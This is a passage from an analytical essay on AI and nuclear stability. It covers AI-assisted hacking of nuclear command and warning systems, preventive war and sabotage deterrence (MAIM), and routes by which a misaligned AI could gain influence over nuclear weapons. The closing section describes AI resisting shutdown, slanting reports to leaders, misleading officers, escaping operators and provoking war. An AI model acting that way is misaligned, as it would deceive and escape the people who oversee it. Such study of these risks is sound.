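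The attacker would also need lasting access. If the owner has a 3 percent chance of finding the intruder each month, the access has about a 48 percent chance of lasting two years. An ordinary software update might also remove the access without the attacker noticing.

Finally, the attacker can't test its malware on the real network, just as it can't rehearse a disarming strike. It would have to use a replica, and the replica's accuracy would be limited by what the attacker knew about a very secret system. AI could help build a better replica, but it couldn't confirm that the enemy hadn't changed the real network since. Stuxnet's makers reportedly tested it on centrifuges like Iran's, but their attack could succeed without damaging every centrifuge, while an attack meant to block a nuclear order would have to work on every route the order could take.

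A shorter disruption might still be useful. Winter-Levy suggests that hacking could give an attacker more time to complete a disarming strike. On Blair's timeline, the last American missiles leave their silos at about the time the first Russian warheads explode, so a delay of even five minutes could trap some missiles in their silos. It would not stop the submarines from retaliating, since they can do so hours or days later. To prevent that, the attacker would have to keep every route closed until it had found every submarine.

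Some states have also arranged to retaliate even if they lose their command system. British missile submarines carry a "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. A commander who concludes that a nuclear attack has destroyed the country opens the letter, which may contain an order to retaliate. Russia's Perimeter system serves a similar purpose.

These arrangements make attacking a command system much less worthwhile, but they also create a danger that a submarine crew cut off by hackers might mistake silence for the destruction of their country. British commanders reportedly check several signs, including whether BBC radio is still broadcasting, and Perimeter reportedly required evidence of a nuclear explosion as well as lost contact. Those checks protect against a hacker who cuts communications, but less well against one who can also falsify the evidence.

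### Making warnings untrustworthy

Pimpale thinks it is unlikely that anyone could hack a launch-on-warning system outright, but he expects AI to find flaws that an attacker could use to confuse the system, delay it or reduce confidence in it.

An intruder would need far less than control of the system to cause a false alarm. In November 1979, a training scenario got into the live computers of the American warning centre and appeared as a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off before officers established that the satellites and radars had detected no attack. An intruder who caused one such incident might be discovered and expelled the same day, but officers would still remember the false alarm when the next warning came.

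They might have doubts even if nobody had broken in. In the earlier example of two independent sensors, an alarm from both was real about 91 percent of the time. Over 10,000 years, the sensors raised about 0.98 real joint alarms and 0.1 false ones. Suppose officers now believe that a hacker would fake a joint alarm once every thousand years, or ten times over the same period. The chance that an alarm is real falls to

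0.98 ÷ (0.98 + 0.1 + 10) ≈ 9 percent.

News that a rival has a much better hacking model could produce this belief without any intrusion at all.

An enemy would rarely want to fake signs that its own forces were launching a nuclear attack, since that might provoke a nuclear response. It would gain more by making officers hesitate during a real attack. Hesitation does little harm to a state with secure submarines, but a state that depends on launch on warning could lose its arsenal.

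### Spying that looks like an attack

Governments have strong reasons to spy on one another's nuclear forces, and what they learn can reassure them. But an intruder who wants to read messages may need much the same access as one who wants to block them, so a government that discovers an intruder cannot easily tell which kind it has found. Even if the code it finds can only copy files, the intruder could have added something more destructive later.

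The danger here comes from an intrusion that fails or is discovered. Suppose that during a crisis over Taiwan, China finds foreign code in a network its missile brigades use. It might reasonably disperse its launchers in case the code is meant to disable them, and American analysts might mistake that for preparation to attack.

The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, someone broke into American military computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but the intruders were two teenagers in California and an Israeli accomplice.

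More capable AI could make each intrusion harder to detect but still lead to more discoveries, because attempts would take less effort and states could make more of them. If a state makes five attempts a year and its rival detects 20 percent, the rival finds one. If AI lets the state make 100 attempts and the rival detects only 5 percent, the rival finds five.

Some intrusions might not be deliberate. Martin reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026. A government might truthfully deny ordering an intrusion and not be believed.

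Winter-Levy expects fear of escalation to make states very cautious about anything that resembles a cyberattack on NC3. That is a good reason to expect few deliberate attacks in peacetime, but a weaker reason to expect little spying, because each government may regard its own spying as routine.

### Satellites and networks with two jobs

The danger grows when the same equipment serves nuclear and conventional forces. American infrared satellites that watch for nuclear missiles also detect conventional ones, which helps troops take cover or shoot the missiles down. Some satellites that would carry a nuclear order also carry ordinary military messages.

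An enemy in a conventional war has good military reasons to interfere with nuclear command and warning systems. For example, China might disrupt a warning satellite so that its conventional missiles can get through to an American air base. That would also leave a gap in the American system that warns of nuclear attack. The United States declared in 2018 that it might consider using nuclear weapons in response to a non-nuclear attack on its nuclear command or warning systems, and Russia made a similar declaration in 2020.

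AI agents could make such accidents more likely. An agent ordered to disable an air-defence network might move from one connected machine to the next until it reached one that also carried warnings of nuclear attack. The agent's operators might not know what that machine did, and the victim might have kept its function secret.

Separate systems would reduce this danger, but they are expensive. Governments may also hope that an enemy will leave a satellite alone if attacking it risks nuclear war. That hope is least realistic when the enemy is losing a conventional war.

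### How AI helps the defenders

Defenders can use the same models to find flaws and fix them first. The maintainers of Linux, a widely used operating system, patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in a single month in autumn 2026, according to Martin's *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (2026). A British project that used AI to examine live government networks found hundreds of possible security problems, some critical.

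The NCSC believes that defenders will keep the structural advantage because they control their own networks and can change them, but only if they invest and act. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has explained that this is difficult because an attacker's AI gets a clear signal when an exploit works, while a defender's AI often gets no such signal when it prevents an attack. A bad patch can also shut down the system it was meant to protect, whereas a failed attack may do the attacker little harm.

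The problem Chismon describes in ordinary organisations is worse for NC3. A faulty repair might block a genuine order or disrupt the safeguards against a false one. Governments have good reason to test each change for months and to keep AI agents from making changes on their own, so known flaws may go unfixed for a long time.

Mathematical proof could remove some of the uncertainty. Unlike ordinary testing, which tries many inputs, a proof covers every input of a stated kind. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. Proofs like these used to take experts years.

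Claude's no-crash proofs apply to 239 starting points in the code, inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and a model of one type of computer, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). They show that the programs will not crash or misuse memory under those conditions. They do not protect against a stolen password, a disloyal technician or a faulty chip.

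Nuclear command software might suit this method well, because it changes rarely and governments will pay a lot to secure it. A proof would help most against attacks on the software that carries orders. It would help much less with mistrust of warnings, because a program can work perfectly and still receive data that someone has altered.

### Does attack or defence gain more, and for how long?

Attackers probably gain more at first, at least against ordinary networks. Until early November 2026, officials had seen record numbers of patches but no matching rise in attacks. Later that month the NCSC reported a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). All the weaknesses involved were already known, and the attackers exploited them before the owners had fixed them.

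Over several years, defenders should gain more than attackers. A repaired flaw no longer helps any attacker, and a proof can rule out a whole class of flaws in a piece of software. This depends on software owners carrying out the repairs and proofs, and on new software not adding flaws faster than they remove old ones.

A lead in hacking AI may be short. KBY Technologies reports that models anyone can download trail the best by four to six months, and that the NCSC expects them to match current hacking ability during 2027. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports a February 2026 estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model six months ahead could complete tasks about 2.4 times as long, which is a real advantage. The gap would be larger if the leading state kept a much stronger model secret.

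But the flaws could last much longer than the lead. Suppose a state gets comparable AI six months after its rival, uses it to find the flaws in its own command network, and then needs three years to replace and test the software. It would be exposed for three and a half years, mostly because of its own engineering and procurement. It could shorten this period by disconnecting equipment, requiring people to confirm orders by a separate route, and keeping older radios as a backup. Small nuclear states with only a few ways to send an order are most at risk until this work is finished.

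Once the work of improving defences is finished, an attacker would probably find it harder than today to block retaliation. But better defences would also catch more spies, so governments might have to interpret more intrusions.

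## Could fear of a rival's AI lead cause a war?

A state that expects a rival's AI to make its submarines or command network vulnerable within a few years may be tempted to launch a preventive attack while it can still fight on roughly equal terms. War could therefore begin before anyone had built the weapons the state feared.

### Why promises may not prevent an attack

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that the leading state could reassure its rivals by promising never to abuse its lead. They write that Russia would take no comfort from an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. Political scientists call this a commitment problem. A state that expects its rival to dominate it later cannot rely on promises the rival makes now, because nobody will be able to enforce them once the rival is dominant.

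An example with invented numbers shows how this can lead to war. Two states compete over a stake worth 1, and each now holds half. A war would give each an even chance of winning everything, which is worth 0.5 on average, but fighting costs each side 0.2, so attacking now is worth 0.3. If the lagging state waits, it keeps 0.5 as long as its rival does not gain dominance, and only 0.1 if the rival does. If *p* is the chance of dominance, waiting is worth

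0.5 × (1 − *p*) + 0.1 × *p* = 0.5 − 0.4*p*.

This is less than 0.3 when *p* is above 50 percent, so attacking pays only if dominance is more likely than not.

Both states would do better with a deal than with a war, because war would shrink the total they have to divide from 1 to 0.6. The leading state could offer the lagging state 0.35 permanently, which would leave both better off than if they fought. But the lagging state knows that the leading state could take 0.9 once it became dominant.

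Nuclear weapons change the result by making war much more destructive. If the losses from war rise to 0.45, attacking is worth only 0.05, less than the 0.1 the lagging state would have under a dominant rival. The lagging state is then worse off attacking, even if its rival is certain to become dominant. But if its leaders think life under a dominant rival would be worth nothing, the state is better off attacking once dominance is more than 90 percent likely.

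| Type of war | Value of attacking now | Value of living under a dominant rival | When attacking pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 0.3 | 0.1 | Dominance more than 50% likely |
| Nuclear retaliation | 0.05 | 0.1 | Never |
| Nuclear retaliation | 0.05 | 0 | Dominance more than 90% likely |

The example makes attacking look better than it probably is, because it assumes a war would settle the matter for good. An attack that only delayed the rival by a year or two would be worth less.

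How leaders imagine losing the AI race also matters. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy raises one possible way to make losing less frightening. The United States could write into its models' specifications that they must not help to overthrow foreign governments, and must block any attempt to build a model without this rule. The rule might outlast the balance of power that produced it. But China would have to check that the models followed it, and Delaney thinks the United States may be reluctant to restrict itself so much.

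### Belief and reality

In the example, *p* is leaders' estimate of the probability, which may be far from the true one. A government that put the chance of dominance at 60 percent when it was really 10 percent would choose a war worth 0.3 over a peace actually worth 0.46 on average.

Karl Mueller of RAND argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that the speed of progress towards AGI matters less for stability than what decision-makers expect from it. Even if no AI could make a disarming strike possible, a state that thinks its rival is about to gain that ability may act on its fear.

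Mueller adds that a motive is not enough for war, because deterrence must also fail. Leaders have always had plenty of reasons to hate and fear one another, yet wars between states are rare. He sees no obvious reason for deterrence to work less well in disputes over AI, unless leaders come to think that AI makes the world much more dangerous. But desperate leaders can abandon caution, as Japan's did when they attacked the United States in 1941 and began a war that proved disastrous for Japan. Mueller can imagine Chinese leaders feeling similarly desperate if they faced a decisive loss in the race to AGI.

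His colleagues Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, analysed three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They also found that a preventive attack is more likely to come from a state trying to preserve a monopoly on AGI than from one trying to prevent a monopoly. A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion. According to the newsletter Import AI, the later paper puts the odds highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect rapid change and a lasting advantage for the first state.

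The finding about monopolies is plausible even though the lagging state has more to fear. That state would have to attack a strong rival based on a forecast. A state that already had AGI would know what the technology could do, would probably expect others to catch up, and might be able to fight with fewer losses. The nuclear precedent is somewhat reassuring, because the United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it.

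RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, a summary republished in Argentina, notes that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure for preventive action especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking large risks over a danger they cannot measure. In the crisis exercises run by Predd and colleagues, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first state to develop it wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the US government's normal procedures. Participants in an exercise don't have to live with the consequences, but the result suggests that beliefs about AGI affect what people are willing to do.

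### If deterrence holds, and if it fails

Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* that the risk of war from fear of a rival's AI lead depends on whether AGI breaks nuclear deterrence. They consider both possibilities.

If deterrence survives, the winner of the race could win conventional wars in other countries much more easily and might start more of them, but it would still have to avoid invading a nuclear-armed state. Paradoxically, there might be many more wars without much more risk of an all-out nuclear one. If the United States lost the race, it might be unable to stop China from expanding in the South China Sea but could still defend its own territory.

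If AGI breaks deterrence, the first state to get it might attack before its rivals had it too.

In the bargaining example, the first possibility raises the value of losing. If the loser keeps 0.35 of the stake, even a conventional attack worth 0.3 is never the better option. Fearon, who expects deterrence to survive, therefore sees less reason for extreme measures to stop China from reaching AGI first. However, governments will have to act before they know which possibility is real. Earlier evidence suggests that a disarming strike on a large nuclear power would be very hard even with a lead in AI, but a government might not want to rely on that judgement for its survival.

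### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Most governments that feared a rival's AI project would try something short of war first. In March 2025 Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed a system of deterrence based on such measures, which they called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). The name is modeled on mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which each side could destroy the other even after being struck first.

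They argue that the only state with superintelligence could dominate all the others. States would therefore watch their rivals' AI projects and sabotage any that looked threatening, starting with covert cyberattacks and escalating, if necessary, to strikes on data centres. Because each state would expect this response, none would make an all-out bid for dominance.

The idea of attacking data centres predates MAIM. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) notes that in 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky called for an international ban on frontier AI development, with signatories willing to bomb a data centre that broke it. His proposal relied on an agreed rule, whereas MAIM could begin without a treaty.

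Hendrycks and his co-authors describe MAIM as something that will happen anyway and is worth improving. Hendrycks and Khoja want states to discuss which activities would provoke sabotage, agree on ways to check one another's data centres, and avoid protecting AI projects so heavily that the protection looks like an escalation. They hope these steps will give way to enforceable agreements.

A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas a state practising MAIM acts while its rival is still only doing research. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford argues that this makes the comparison with nuclear deterrence misleading, because progress in AI has no line as clear as a nuclear attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, though critics judge it as if it did. A developer may fear sabotage even if it would never find out who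 was responsible.

The earlier example shows why sabotage is more tempting than war. If sabotage lowers a state's expected value by 0.02 and halves the chance of the rival's dominance, it is worthwhile when that chance is above 10 percent. If it also has a 10 percent chance of leading to nuclear war, which the example values at 0.05, it is worthwhile only above about 30 percent. The argument for MAIM therefore depends on whether states can detect a threatening project in time, whether sabotage would stop it, and whether the conflict would stay limited.

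### Would rivals notice in time?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that states can count chips and data centres fairly well, but that these may be poor measures of progress. Satellites cannot detect better algorithms. His example is DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that surprised American officials in January 2025 because its developers had needed much less computing power than American companies used for comparable models.

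Overestimating a rival's progress could be dangerous, and so could underestimating it. If China stockpiled chips for a national cloud-computing service, the United States might mistake this for a rush to superintelligence and sabotage a harmless project. If American spies missed a new model design, they might not raise the alarm until it was too late. Arnold also describes a spiral in which each side expects to be attacked once it seems close to superintelligence, and so decides to attack first. More spying would help each side judge the other's progress, but spies who can monitor a project can often steal from it, so each side has a reason to keep them out.

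Hendrycks and Khoja think an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors with no human involvement, is visible and alarming enough to serve as a red line. They expect it to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. Another critic, David Abecassis, thinks it could take only days or weeks.

Delaney argues that MAIM works only if AI progresses at the right speed. If progress is too fast, China is caught by surprise, and if it is too slow, the United States never gains enough of a lead to be worth attacking. He also expects the threshold for a response to be unclear, because a developer can automate its research gradually and never take a step large enough to provoke one.

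Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not require exact red lines. Nobody has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, although the United States has never said exactly what it would do in response. This is a fair point about vague threats, but a state that attacks a power grid knows that it is attacking, while a laboratory that lets its AI do somewhat more of the research each month may not know that its government's rival sees this as a threat.

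### Would sabotage work without starting a war?

The largest AI projects are vulnerable to attack. Hendrycks and Khoja note that the projects' data centres cost billions of dollars and are so large and hot that developers cannot easily move them underground. Security is lax at most laboratories, and the best chips come from a few fragile supply chains. Protecting all of this would take years and slow the research.

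Even so, the threat of sabotage might not deter a state from racing. Rehman, Mueller and a third RAND researcher, Michael Mazarr, argued that a state gains little by giving in, since halting its own project would leave it about as badly off as losing the project to sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM would still help against a state that insisted on racing. The state would have to spend money on protection, it might choose less threatening methods, and its refusal to negotiate would reveal its intentions. Spending on protection and choosing less threatening methods would slow a race, but a rival that became sure of the state's hostile intentions might turn to more violent measures.

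Delaney lists the possible actions in order of severity:

1. cyberattacks on data centres and training runs
2. sabotage that nobody can trace, such as paying criminals to cut cables
3. assassinations of leading researchers
4. conventional missile strikes on data centres and power supplies
5. small nuclear strikes on the same targets
6. nuclear explosions high above the United States, to destroy electronics over a wide area

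He considers each step much less likely than the one before. Starting with the mildest actions would give the two sides time to negotiate, and a gradual response could show the United States how serious China was. But those actions are also the easiest to recover from. Mueller writes that crippling the American AI industry by force would take more than a few strikes with low casualties, and that an attack on that scale might involve nuclear weapons. China may therefore be unable to stop the project by force without starting a war.

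The fourth step is already close to nuclear war. An intercontinental missile aimed at a data centre in Virginia would set off the same sensors as a nuclear attack, and the US president would have minutes to guess whether it carried a nuclear warhead.

Retaliation in kind may not deter sabotage either. Mueller compares a state that is losing the race to a chess player who would gladly trade a rook for the opponent's queen. If both sides destroyed each other's data centres, the state that was behind would lose less. To deter its rival, the leading state would have to threaten something worse than damage to the rival's AI, and that threat would be harder to believe.

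Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he thinks there is a 60 percent chance that China will use sabotage to delay American AI by at least six months, and then a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplying these gives about a 25 percent chance that MAIM works as described. They also imply about a 17 percent chance that China's sabotage succeeds but the United States does not back down, the outcome most likely to escalate. These are one researcher's guesses, but they show that someone can take MAIM seriously and still expect it to fail more often than it works.

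Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics often blame MAIM for problems that come from the race to superintelligence. They argue that without MAIM, states would have the same fears and poor information, but fewer agreed ways of handling them. That is a good argument for discussing red lines and inspections, but a weaker one for deliberately leaving AI projects open to sabotage, since a government that expected to be a target would also have reason to prepare its own attacks.

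### Is a faster race safer?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist, argues in her essay for the 2025 collection that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how far anyone else has got. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other, which contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Because a longer period of uncertainty leaves more chances for a serious mistake, she thinks a quick and fairly open move to AGI could be safer than a slow one.

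She also expects AGI itself to help. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would react to sanctions or a blockade, and if both sides' simulations produced similar results, each would find the other easier to predict.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, argues in the same collection that the danger comes from the race, because competition leads developers to neglect safety and states to assume the worst about their rivals. Cold War deterrence became fairly stable only after years of theory, diplomacy and contact between armed forces. AI could change the balance within weeks or months. A state that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike first, even on incomplete information.

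Part of this disagreement is about how long the dangerous period would last and how high the risk would be each year. Ten uncertain years with a 1 percent chance of war in each carry a total risk of about 10 percent, as do two years of racing at 5 percent a year. A faster transition is safer only if it shortens the dangerous period by a larger factor than it raises the yearly risk, and nobody has good estimates of either.

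Kreps assumes that governments can see roughly how capable their rivals' AI systems are, and admits that a state that is open about its AI while its rival keeps secrets could lose out. Clear information can also cause a crisis. The Cuban Missile Crisis began when American aircraft photographed the missile sites. If openness showed that a rival was six months from a decisive lead, it would remove the uncertainty, but the commitment problem would remain because the rival still could not credibly promise not to exploit that lead.

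Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years, but Brundage expected AI to do almost all valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. Progress since then has been closer to Brundage's forecast. If he is right about the pace, the uncertain period will be short whatever governments choose, and they will have little time to build the openness that Kreps relies on.

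### Making it less frightening to fall behind

In RAND's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a different response. They advise the United States to prepare for the transition to AGI however it goes, without staking its security on winning the race or trying to slow it down. They recommend making the American AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces as those forces change. The strategy is inspired by the developments that made the superpowers' nuclear rivalry more stable. In nuclear strategy, a force that can "ride out" an attack can survive it and respond afterwards, so its leaders do not have to act in a hurry.

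In the bargaining example, this strategy would make falling behind less harmful. If a state could keep 0.25 of the stake under a dominant rival, instead of 0.1, a conventional attack would be worthwhile only if the rival were more than 80 percent likely to become dominant. The state that adopted the strategy would therefore have less reason to attack. The strategy would do less for China, which would face an American AI project that was just as frightening and harder to sabotage.

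This puts it in direct conflict with MAIM, which depends on AI projects staying vulnerable. Mueller acknowledges in his earlier essay that a state cannot fully protect its AI and also reassure its rival by leaving that AI exposed. He prefers measures that threaten nobody, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify who carried out an attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* also rejects threats of preventive war and recommends restraint, assurance and resilience on all sides. If both countries became more resilient, each would have less to fear from losing, but also one less way to stop the other.

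Mueller also advises a leading state not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. Companies have an incentive to exaggerate, because dramatic claims attract investment. According to Import AI, telling policymakers how powerful AI may become could help them prepare, but it could also give them the beliefs that make a preventive attack most likely.

### Smaller steps that also raise the risk

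A frightened government has many options besides attacking. It could build more weapons, keep them on higher alert, or let more people order a launch. It would lose far less from these steps than from a war, so it would take them at much lower levels of fear. If a step brings a certain loss of 0.01 but raises the value of living under a dominant rival from 0.1 to 0.3, it is worth taking when the chance of dominance is above 5 percent.

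Raising alert levels is more dangerous than adding submarines, because it leaves less time to discover a false alarm and may look like preparation for an attack. Extra submarines make an arsenal harder to destroy without requiring anyone to launch quickly, though a rival may respond by building more weapons.

One of the more extreme possibilities Goldstein and Salib describe is that the US government, fearing that AI-guided drones might assassinate the president, could also let other people order a nuclear launch. Killing one person would then be less likely to paralyse the country, but a single mistaken or disloyal officer could more easily start a war.

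Some states might also build "dead hand" systems that launch automatically unless someone regularly sends a coded message to stop them. A single missed message could then cause an accidental launch. If the message is due once a day and has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing to arrive, the chance of at least one failure in 30 years is about 10 percent. Designers could reduce the risk of an accidental launch by making the system wait for several missed messages, but every day of waiting would also give an attacker more time to disable it.

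A weaker state could even hide a stockpile of nuclear weapons somewhere remote and threaten to detonate it there, counting on the climate damage to deter everyone. No missile defence could stop this. Goldstein and Salib regard all these measures as extraordinarily dangerous, but think a government that feared domination enough might adopt them.

Such choices could make nuclear war more likely even if no state came close to dominance. Fearon, who is otherwise sceptical about AGI's effect on deterrence, also warns that AGI might lead to arms racing and dangerous changes in how states control their weapons.

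### Do governments hold these fears?

There is not much public evidence that China's government is racing to build AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up the government's list of priorities but is not the "North Star" for China's AI community that it is in Silicon Valley. *PLA Daily translation reflections on warfare brought by AGI* reports that most experts doubt China has a government-led push for AGI. China's AI plan of August 2025 sets targets for AI use of 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, but contains little about building the most advanced systems. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean "general-purpose AI", so documents that use it may not be about AGI.

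A large gap in this evidence is the defence sector, where fear of an American lead would matter most. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who found little sign of a Chinese AGI programme, acknowledged that he could not see into that sector. The evidence is also about whether China is racing, which is a separate question from whether it fears an American lead. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might be content to let the United States reach AGI first and then copy it. In that case, they would want to steal American research and would have little reason to destroy it.

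American discussion is more open. In an August 2026 report, CNAS urged American policymakers to rehearse, in a simulated crisis, when and how they might intervene to prevent a Chinese AGI. Its author, Jacob Stokes, also wrote that the government should consider military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brought China close to AGI. The OECD's *US Think Tank Proposes Military Strikes on Chinese AI Data Centers* (2026), an automated summary, says that many critics called the suggestion reckless. A think tank does not speak for the government, but Chinese analysts may wonder whether officials are considering the same thing.

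When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, they discussed AI and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks. Data centres have meanwhile become military targets for reasons unrelated to a race to AGI. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its war with the United States. That attack makes a strike on a rival's AI infrastructure easier to imagine, especially if the two countries are already at war over something else.

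## Could a misaligned AI gain influence over nuclear weapons?

A government that fears a rival's AI usually assumes the rival will control it. A misaligned AI, whose goals differ from those its developers intended, might obey neither side. Some writers worry that such an AI would seek influence over nuclear weapons to protect itself or serve some other goal. Nobody has seen an AI attempt this, so the worry is based on arguments about future systems and on much milder misbehaviour in current ones.

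### The argument for AI takeover

Rendall and colleagues start from the fact that developers cannot be sure what goals they have given an AI. Reinforcement learning, a common training method, rewards a model for its behaviour, but many different goals could produce the same behaviour. Those goals may lead the AI to behave very differently in situations unlike its training.

Rendall and colleagues argue that power is useful for almost any goal. An AI assigned to find new drugs cannot find any if it is shut down, and could find more with extra computers and money. It would therefore have a reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, even if it hated no one and was not conscious. If it were also far more capable than people, it could probably get its way. They compare people trying to control a determined superintelligence to small children trying to control an adult.

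Competition could also push AIs to gather power. Each state will want AIs that serve its interests, and an AI that gathers little power may lose influence to one that gathers more. Many international relations scholars explain the behaviour of states in much the same way.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) believes that human extinction is the default outcome unless governments halt AI development. Rendall and colleagues are less certain. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40 percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043, and a review from the same year in which Rose Hadshar found it hard to be extremely confident either that the danger was large or that it was absent.

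Sceptics dispute every part of the argument. Some expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to adopt the values people would hold if they were impartial and fully rational. Rendall and colleagues reply that an AI might recognise those values and still not act on them. Others, including the philosopher David Thorstad, doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly into a superintelligence. If it doesn't, people might have many years to notice and correct any bad goals it has.

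The claim about power applies best to agents that pursue large, open-ended goals over months or years. An AI whose only goal is to finish a report by noon would gain little from controlling nuclear weapons. AI companies are trying to build agents that work for longer with less supervision, so the claim may come to apply to more AI systems.

### Five routes to influence

In May 2025 the RAND researchers Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*, they considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear use. A government could give AI a role in the decision, AI could deceive the people who decide, or AI could take control of nuclear systems without permission. An AI might also persuade or threaten people, or provoke a war between states.

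| Route | What the AI would need | What stands in the way | Does it need a connection to nuclear systems? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority that people hand over | Enough trust to receive it | Governments' refusal to give it | Yes |
| Slanted information | A role in preparing reports or advice | Independent sources and human checks | No |
| Intrusion into networks | Exceptional hacking ability and a way in | Isolated systems, launch codes, two-person rules | Yes |
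| Persuasion or coercion | Influence over leaders or crews | Advisers, staff vetting, two-person rules | No |
| Provoking war | The ability to make one state blame another | Investigation, hotlines, leaders' caution | No |

Launch codes, two-person rules and isolated networks mainly guard against unauthorized orders. They offer much less protection when a president gives an authorized order for bad reasons.

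An AI with formal authority over nuclear weapons could influence their use without hacking into any system. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) warns that an AI assigned to maintain deterrence could treat ambiguous signals as threats and escalate faster than people could follow. A capable AI might make fewer such mistakes and still have the wrong goal. For example, developers might train it to prevent enemy attacks and score it in simulations by how few attacks occur, but forget to penalise it for attacking first. The AI might then learn to favour a disarming first strike, because an enemy without missiles can't attack.

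Even if a government decides to keep this authority for itself, the authority could still pass to a machine without any formal decision. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* describes a system inside nuclear command that misleads officers about how it operates. People would appear to be in charge while the system in effect made the decision. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that authority could pass even to AIs that follow instructions, because competition may lead people to rely on them more and more until human control means little.

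Honest models can mislead leaders by mistake, but a misaligned model could consistently slant its summaries in one direction. Each summary would look defensible on its own. If the same model also helped the planning staff and the diplomats, leaders might receive the same slanted account from three offices and mistake it for independent agreement.

This kind of influence requires little more than good writing and a role in preparing information for leaders, and current models already have both. Slanting an account of an enemy's intentions is easier than inventing a missile attack, which radars and satellites would contradict. RAND's *Will Artificial Intelligence Undermine Nuclear Stability?* (2018) had already pointed out that AI could make nuclear war more likely without controlling the weapons.

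**Intrusion.** An AI would face the most obstacles if it tried to take direct control of nuclear weapons. It would have to reach an isolated network, work out how to use rare and secret equipment, and produce an order with valid codes. For American silo-based missiles, two officers must then act together, and normally a second crew must do the same. The AI would need more than hacking ability to obtain the codes and get the crews to cooperate.

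The obstacles could weaken. The Federation of American Scientists' *2026 on the precipice* (2026) warns that moving American nuclear command from analogue to digital equipment will bring "unprecedented vulnerabilities" along with more speed and resilience. If a government automated the work of its launch crews, it would remove another obstacle. Until then, a rogue AI is much more likely to disrupt a nuclear network than to launch a missile through it.

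A misaligned AI might even gain influence over nuclear weapons by accident. In 2017 the NotPetya malware, which Russian military hackers aimed at Ukraine, spread to companies around the world. An AI agent that had escaped its operators' control could similarly reach a military network while looking for computing power.

**Persuasion and coercion.** Rendall and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Kobi Hackenburg and others in which AI systems were more persuasive than expert humans. But convincing an officer to help start a nuclear war is far harder than changing someone's opinion, and the two-person rule makes it harder still. If an AI had a 1 in 100 chance of winning over each officer, and their decisions were independent, it would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of winning over both. If the second officer gave in half the time once the first had, the chance would be 1 in 200. Even if both gave in,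 they might not have the codes.

The American president can order a nuclear launch without anyone else's agreement. A persuasive AI would therefore have more to gain from influencing the president, or the president's few trusted advisers, than from influencing a missile crew.

An AI could also find a government willing to cooperate. Lukas Gloor, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, suggests it might offer itself to states with little to lose and promise to help them dominate the world. A weak nuclear state might accept, believing it could control its new ally. People with the authority to give orders would then be helping the AI, so codes would not stop it.

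**Provoking war.** An AI could attack one state's networks and make another state look responsible. RAND ran an exercise in which participants advised the president on a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) report in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* that a key need was to work out who was behind the attack. A government that blamed the wrong state might retaliate before anyone discovered the mistake.

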